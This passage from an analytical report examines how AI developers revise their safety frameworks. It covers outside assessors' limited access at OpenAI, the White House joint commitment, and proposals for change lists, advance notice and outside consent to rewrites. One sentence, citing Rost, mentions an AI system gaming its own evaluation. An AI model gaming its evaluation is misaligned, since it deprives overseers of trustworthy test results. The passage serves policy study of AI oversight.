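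Conversations with staff are more restricted. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards existed yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

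Access to Slack could be essential for noticing a rewrite in advance, even if it may be helpful but not necessary for testing a model. Staff would probably argue about a new policy in messages and meetings long before anyone changed the text. None of the four projects covers plans to revise the Preparedness Framework, so an assessor would learn of a draft only by accident and might be unable to publish the discovery.

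Assessors could still reveal the conditions that tend to come before a rewrite. They can see whether staff have drifted from the current rules and whether a model is close to a threshold that would make a promise hard to keep. METR has already done something like this at Anthropic, using the company's private figures. Anthropic's policy now includes rules for outside review of its Risk Reports, so this kind of warning could become routine there.

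Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which limits what the public gains from its testing. Astra was still such a model in August 2026, when OpenAI decided that it might be Critical. Under the same terms, Transluce could not have published any test results on Astra until OpenAI released it. Transluce's unredacted findings would have gone to the Safety and Security Committee, so OpenAI's own overseers would have been warned before the public.

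The pilot is itself an example of a narrowed promise. The narrower agreements came about nine weeks after Altman's pledge, and no safety framework recorded the change because the pledge was a social media post. Mowshowitz concludes that the pilot does not meet the pledge, but he welcomes it as a voluntary step by OpenAI and hopes it will lead to more. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with broader access in early 2027.

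### The White House commitment

OpenAI presented the pilot as a way to meet a different promise, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. President Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

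The companies agreed to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models, give the staff who oversee them enough power, and accept independent audits. An independent board-level committee is to review internal reports on how the controls are working. Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce any of this, and that Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, was more favourable and saw a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but said important questions remained open.

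The commitment could give a company's own board more warning. A committee that regularly reads reports on safety controls should notice when a promise is becoming hard to keep, perhaps a year before anyone proposes to drop it. But the controls cover how companies manage their models, and a committee that learned of a planned rewrite would have no evident duty to tell the public. The audits would help outsiders more, if the auditors can publish their findings and they compare a company's practice with its written policy.

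One advantage of a joint text is that no company can quietly edit it. A signatory that changes its mind has to withdraw openly or stop complying, and noncompliance is easier to hide. Public evidence on whether the companies kept their 2023 commitments to the White House is patchy, which is not an encouraging precedent.

### Lists, advance notice and outside consent

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition of accountability that helps compare the proposals for reform. Under this definition, outsiders need information about what an organisation does, a debate in which it has to justify itself, and the power to impose consequences.

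Zhu's proposed duty to list every material change would give outsiders better information, as long as they could check the list against the text. A long explanation is no substitute for such a list. Across the eight revisions that came with an explanation, companies that published more separate items tended to leave fewer changes unidentified (a rank correlation of −0.58), and the correlation with word count was weaker (−0.24). A redline would technically satisfy the duty, but it can hide an important change among hundreds of trivial edits. Either form would be published with the new version, so it would help outsiders detect a rewrite but not prevent one.

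A rule could require developers to publish a draft 30 days before weakening a commitment, except in emergencies, and let them strengthen one immediately. Rost distinguishes secrecy that disclosure can fix from cases where an AI system games its own evaluation. A draft policy is an ordinary company secret of the first kind, so publishing it would give employees, customers and regulators a chance to debate the change and point out a lost safeguard before the company had publicly committed itself to the new text.

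The rule would need a way to classify changes that strengthen a commitment in some respects and weaken it in others. Zhu's figures imply that roughly a sixth of the material changes to existing commitments were of this kind. If developers could call these changes strengthenings, many weakenings would not be subject to the notice period. Counting them as weakenings, as Zhu does, would be safer.

Requiring outside consent for a rewrite would be the strongest check. The attorneys general's conditions already require OpenAI to get something like this consent for changes to its structure, but not for changes to its safety framework. Gallagher favours independent standards of the kind used in accounting. In the United States, a nonprofit board overseen by a federal regulator writes the accounting rules, so a company cannot rewrite the rules its auditors apply. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have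 proposed an equivalent for AI, in which the government sets the required outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways of achieving them. A developer could still revise its own framework, but could not go below the common minimum.

Gallagher argues that audits would achieve little without such a minimum. An auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably find that it had, because the framework requires so little. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, a post by an early advocate of these policies, likewise argues that voluntary adoption is no substitute for regulation. By contrast, the policy writer Dean Ball thinks that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that leaving the details to developers is arguably a strength of SB 53.

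### The case against making revision harder

Any of these rules could delay changes a framework needs. Anthropic's ambiguous thresholds, for example, would have stayed in force longer if its policy had been harder to amend. Under the simple cost model, a fixed burden on every revision would also make rewrites rarer but larger.

A delay would do the least harm where a company wants to be more careful, because it can change its practice first, as OpenAI did in August 2026. Delay would be more harmful where a company loosens a rule for good reason, as Anthropic said it did when it lengthened the interval between tests. A 30-day notice period would have been a minor nuisance in that case, but a regulator that took a year to consent could have forced the company to keep running hurried tests.

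Developers might also respond by promising less. Anthropic's thin compliance framework is some evidence of this. Gallagher sees the document as an attempt to minimise the company's obligations. It may also reflect ordinary legal caution, since a company that faces fines for breaking a promise will want to be sure it can keep it. If either explanation is right, stricter rules on revision will produce thinner documents unless the law also sets a minimum for their contents. Companies could also put new promises in blog posts and essays, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026.

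Even if a company needed an outside body's consent to change its policy, a refusal might not make it keep its old commitments. Williams and Freund think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave commitments in its policy that it won't follow. If an outside body had blocked version 3.0, Anthropic's policy would still have contained a promise to pause, and its leaders would have doubted that pausing alone made sense. The body would also have needed the power to enforce that promise and enough access to Anthropic's models and tests to know when the company was breaking it.
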